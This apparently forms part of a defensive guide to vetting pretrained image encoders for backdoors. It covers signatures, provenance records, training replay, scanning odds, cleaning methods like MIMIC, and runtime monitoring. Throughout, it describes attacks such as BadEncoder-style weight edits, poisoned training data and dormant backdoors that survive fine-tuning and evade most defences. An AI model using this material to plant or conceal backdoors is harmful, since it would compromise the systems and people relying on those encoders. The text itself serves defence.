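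In Tan and colleagues' example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate scans the files, quarantines the model, and records what is missing and what would fix it, such as repackaging the weights in a safe format. The team may also load the model in an isolated environment, and if the model then tries to contact an outside server, the gate can block it.

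The position paper by Tan and colleagues reports no measurements. They plan to measure how many threats trigger a check, how long the checks take and how often the gate holds up harmless models. They acknowledge that static analysis can't fully detect subtle backdoors. Their planned test uses backdoored models with insufficient provenance, which a gate can quarantine for their incomplete records alone. A harder test would use a backdoored model with a valid signature and complete records, both of which a dishonest trainer can supply.

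### Which check stops which attacker

The table assumes the customer carries out each check properly. "Own record" means a provenance record from the trainer's own hardened platform, and "outside record" means one from a separate build service or trusted hardware.

| Check | Cost | An outsider swaps the file | An insider alters the finished weights | The trainer lies about the run | Someone poisons the data | Someone tampers with the starting weights or tools |
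|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | Under a minute for a small encoder | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Signature | Seconds for most encoders | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Own record | Little for the customer | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Outside record | Under 8% more training time in Atlas's tests | Yes | Yes | Yes, barring an accomplice or a physical attack | No | No |
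| Replay of a random 1% of steps | 1% of the training compute, plus stored checkpoints | Yes | 1% chance, if he records the change as one step | Probably, if hundreds of steps are false | No | No |
| Full replay | A second training run, and slower training for the supplier | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Inspection of the recipe | From minutes of computing to weeks of reading | No | No | No | Often | In part |

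A full replay and an inspection of the recipe complement each other, because without a replay or a trustworthy record, the inspected recipe may not be the one that produced the customer's file.

Most of these checks also depend on decisions the supplier made before training. If the supplier kept no checkpoints and used ordinary software, a customer cannot get an exact replay of the training afterwards, even by paying for one. For many existing encoders, the customer has only a scan, a digest and whatever the supplier has chosen to publish.

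### A procedure for encoders

A customer can adapt the gate to encoders by adding a scan, an inspection and a replay. The quickest checks come first, so that the customer doesn't spend weeks on a file that would fail in the first minute.

1. Check the format and the loading code. If loading the weights can run code, quarantine the encoder until somebody has converted it safely. If the code is malicious, block it.
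2. Verify the signature. If the files don't match the signed digests after a fresh download, block them. If there is no signature, quarantine the encoder and ask the publisher for a digest through another channel.
3. Scan the encoder. If the scanner recovers a patch that also works on new pictures, block the encoder. If it raises an alarm that nobody can confirm, quarantine the encoder and try a different scanner.
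4. Read the provenance record. If it contradicts the file, block the encoder. If it names an unfamiliar repository or setting, quarantine the encoder until the supplier explains. If there is no record, continue, but treat the training as unknown.
5. Inspect the data, the starting weights and the network's layout. If poisoned pictures turn up, block the encoder. If the supplier hasn't disclosed these things, continue, but only towards a restricted use.
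6. Replay the run, or a sample of it, if the supplier has made that possible. If the supplier promised identical bits and the customer gets different ones on the stated setup, quarantine the encoder until somebody finds the cause.
7. Accept the encoder for a named use, with or without restrictions, or reject it. Write down its digest, the evidence and the reasons.

Quarantine needs a deadline and a person in charge. Otherwise a busy team may start using the encoder because nobody has formally rejected it.

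ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, gives some official backing to the written record in the last step. It requires organisations that use a model which is not well documented or secured to be able to justify the choice in writing, for example on the grounds that no other supplier exists. They must also assess the risk, add controls to reduce it and share the document with end users.

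An acceptance applies only to the exact file that was checked. Fine-tuning produces a new file, which the team should also scan because a dormant backdoor may have become active. The team should not count on fine-tuning to clean a suspect encoder either. Jin and colleagues tried seven defences against their dormant backdoor. Six either failed to remove it reliably without a substantial loss of accuracy or stopped working after further fine-tuning on clean data. The exception was CLIP-Inspector, which works only on CLIP.

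### How much a scan should change the decision

Suppose one in 1,000 encoders from a certain kind of supplier has a backdoor, and a scanner detects 90% of backdoored encoders and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured how common backdoored encoders are.

Among a million such encoders, 1,000 have a backdoor. The scanner flags 900 of them and misses 100. It also flags 49,950 of the 999,000 clean encoders and passes the other 949,050. So 100 of the 949,150 encoders that pass have a backdoor, or about 1 in 9,500. Of the 50,850 it flags, 900 have one, or about 1.8%.

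The same calculation is quicker with odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{backdoor}\mid\text{result})}{P(\text{clean}\mid\text{result})}=\frac{P(\text{backdoor})}{P(\text{clean})}\times\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{backdoor})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{clean})}$$

The last fraction is the factor by which the scan result changes the odds of a backdoor. For an alarm it is $0.90/0.05=18$, and for a clean scan it is $0.10/0.95$, or about 0.11. If the scanner can't detect that kind of backdoor, it flags backdoored and clean encoders equally often, so the fraction is 1 and the chance of a backdoor stays at 1 in 1,000 whatever the result.

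| Illustrative case | Before the scan | After a clean scan | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scanner can see this kind of backdoor | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 9,500 | 1.8% |
| The scanner can see half of the likely backdoors | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,800 | 0.9% |
| The scanner can't see this kind of backdoor | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| A stranger's upload, and the scanner can see this kind of backdoor | 1 in 20 | 1 in 180 | 49% |

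The most realistic case is probably the one in which half of the likely backdoors are of a kind the scanner can detect. Feng and colleagues designed DECREE for fixed triggers that work on images of every class, and a careful attacker can choose another kind. With that coverage, a customer who assumes that a clean scan has cut her risk almost tenfold overestimates the reduction by a factor of about five.

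The records matter even to someone who scans. After a clean scan, the stranger's upload is still more likely to have a backdoor than the other supplier's encoder was before anyone scanned it. A signature from a known publisher lowers the estimated probability of a backdoor before scanning, but by how much is a matter of judgement.

An alarm is worth investigating even though it is probably false. If an attack through the encoder would cost the team $10 million (again an illustrative figure), a 1.8% chance of a backdoor means an expected loss of up to about $177,000, which would justify several days of investigation. If a second scanner with the same error rates also gave an alarm, the probability would rise from 1.8% to about 24%, provided the two scanners make their mistakes independently. Their mistakes are probably not independent if both scanners search for small patches.

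### Three hypothetical encoders

Donaghy and colleagues distinguish three kinds of model. Open-weight models have public weights, open-source models also have public data and a public training recipe, and fully auditable models have training that anyone can reproduce exactly. The three invented encoders below follow that division. Each comes in a safe format with a valid signature and has passed a DECREE scan.

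**ClosedNet** comes from a large company that keeps its training data private. The customer has established that the company released these files and that nobody has changed them since. She also has some evidence that no small patch activates a backdoor. She has to assume that the company is honest, that no insider altered the weights before signing, and that the data and starting weights were clean. The company's reputation supports the first assumption, but an honest company can still miss poisoned pictures in its training data.

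ClosedNet would be reasonable for searching a photo archive, where a wrong result does little harm. It would also suit a system whose pictures all come from the team's own cameras in a closed building. It should not be the only check on who may enter that building.

**OpenNet** comes with its full dataset, code, settings and seed. The customer repeats the training and gets an encoder that is about as accurate but has different weights. This is normal with ordinary training software, as *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on an open search system, also notes.

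She has established that the recipe produces an encoder of this quality, and she can search the data for poison. But she still has to assume that the released weights came from that recipe, because OpenNet's trainer could have run the BadEncoder step afterwards. With published checkpoints, she could replay chosen intervals of the run, as *OVIG* (2026) proposes, but a small edit to the weights could fall within the margin she has to allow for rounding.

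If her main worry is a dishonest trainer, OpenNet's weights are therefore hardly safer than ClosedNet's. If she worries more about poisoned data, OpenNet is better, because she and others can look for it. OpenNet would be reasonable for work that a person checks before anyone acts on it, such as picking out photographs of damaged roads for a repair crew. She could also use the encoder she has already trained from OpenNet's published recipe, an option ClosedNet does not offer. That encoder contains no changes that OpenNet's trainer made after training, though it may still contain a backdoor from the data or the tools.

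Anyone can reproduce ReplayNet's training run bit for bit. The supplier published every file, regular checkpoints, and starting weights drawn from a public random value. Between them, independent auditors have replayed the whole run, and their digests matched the published ones.

This establishes the match claim and rules out undisclosed data and later changes to the weights. The customer still has to assume that the data inspection caught any effective poison and that the training library contains no malicious code.

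Unless she repeats the run herself, she also has to trust that the auditors covered all of it. Open-1B, for example, has about 810 stretches of up to 100 steps between checkpoints. If 810 auditors each chose one at random, they would leave about 300 unchecked. So somebody has to assign the stretches, preferably each to several auditors who don't know each other.

ReplayNet would be reasonable for a job with serious consequences if a separate safeguard exists. For instance, a car could use it to read speed limit signs if the car also checked the result against a map. Nobody appears to have released an image encoder with this much evidence, so a customer who insists on that evidence will have to commission an encoder or train her own.

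### What to do when evidence is missing

The simplest response is to choose another supplier. An encoder that is slightly less accurate but has a signature, a public dataset and a standard layout may be the better choice. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance from agencies in eight countries that New Zealand's NCSC published in March 2026, recommends trusted and transparent sources but warns that they don't eliminate all risk.

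A team could also train its own smaller encoder. Feng and colleagues remark that a customer with the whole training dataset could train a new encoder instead of scanning the old one. The new encoder will be clean only if the data are, so this option suits a team with many pictures from its own cameras better than one that downloads them from the web. A small encoder is often enough for a narrow task such as sorting parts on a production line, but it may lose too much accuracy on a task with thousands of varied classes.

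A team that can't replace a suspect encoder may try to clean it. One approach trains a fresh encoder to imitate the suspect one on clean pictures, which don't activate the backdoor. MIMIC, the method in *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (2024), also guides the new encoder towards the harmless parts of what the old one learned. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) describes a method that needs less computation, which filters the encoder's internal channels and trains less than 1% of its parameters. But MIMIC was among the six defences that did not reliably stop Jin and colleagues' dormant backdoor, so the restrictions on a suspect encoder should still apply after it has been cleaned.

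#### Limiting what a trigger could do

Tan and colleagues recommend giving a model as few permissions as possible, restricting its access to files and the network, and keeping central logs. These measures limit the damage from malicious code in the release. They do little against a backdoor in the weights, which acts through the encoder's normal output. For example, a backdoored encoder can cause a classifier to identify a stranger as an employee without any network access.

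The team therefore has to limit what the system does with that output. A door could require a badge as well as a matching face. A content filter could send doubtful pictures to a person instead of publishing them automatically. Limiting repeated attempts also helps, since an attacker whose trigger works 70% of the time will get through 97% of the time with three tries.

Hou and colleagues point out that the attacker also has to get a triggered picture into the system. The source of the pictures therefore matters as much as the source of the encoder. Anyone can upload a triggered picture to a public website. With a fixed camera, the attacker has to bring the trigger into view, perhaps as a sticker, and it has to still work when the light and angle change.

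The joint guidance also suggests ensembles, in which a team compares several models on the same problem. A customer could run encoders from two suppliers, each with its own classifier, and stop whenever the classifiers disagree. A trigger planted in one encoder would usually have no effect on the other. But running two encoders doubles the computing, and ordinary mistakes also cause disagreements. If each classifier is right 95% of the time, they could disagree on up to 10% of ordinary pictures. The encoders also need different training data and different ancestors, because two that learned from the same poisoned pictures may share a backdoor.

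#### Monitoring pictures in use

If the stakes justify it, the team can check each picture before acting on the result. BackdoorIDS does this by gradually covering the picture. Huang and colleagues found that it took about 0.2 seconds per picture for a CLIP vision transformer on one graphics card. It cut the success rate of the BadCLIP attack from 99.99% to 4.12%.

At that test's 26% false-alarm rate, a door camera that takes 1,000 pictures a day would send about 260 harmless ones to a guard, which may be manageable. A busy website could monitor only the pictures that lead to an important action.

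Logs are useful even without a detector. ETSI requires operators to log system and user actions to help investigate incidents. If someone discovers a trigger a year later, a team that has kept its input images can search them to see whether anyone used the trigger.

ETSI also recommends that operators be able to restore a known good state. A classifier trained on one encoder's embeddings won't work with another's, so the team should keep its labelled data and a spare encoder, with a classifier already trained on the spare's embeddings.
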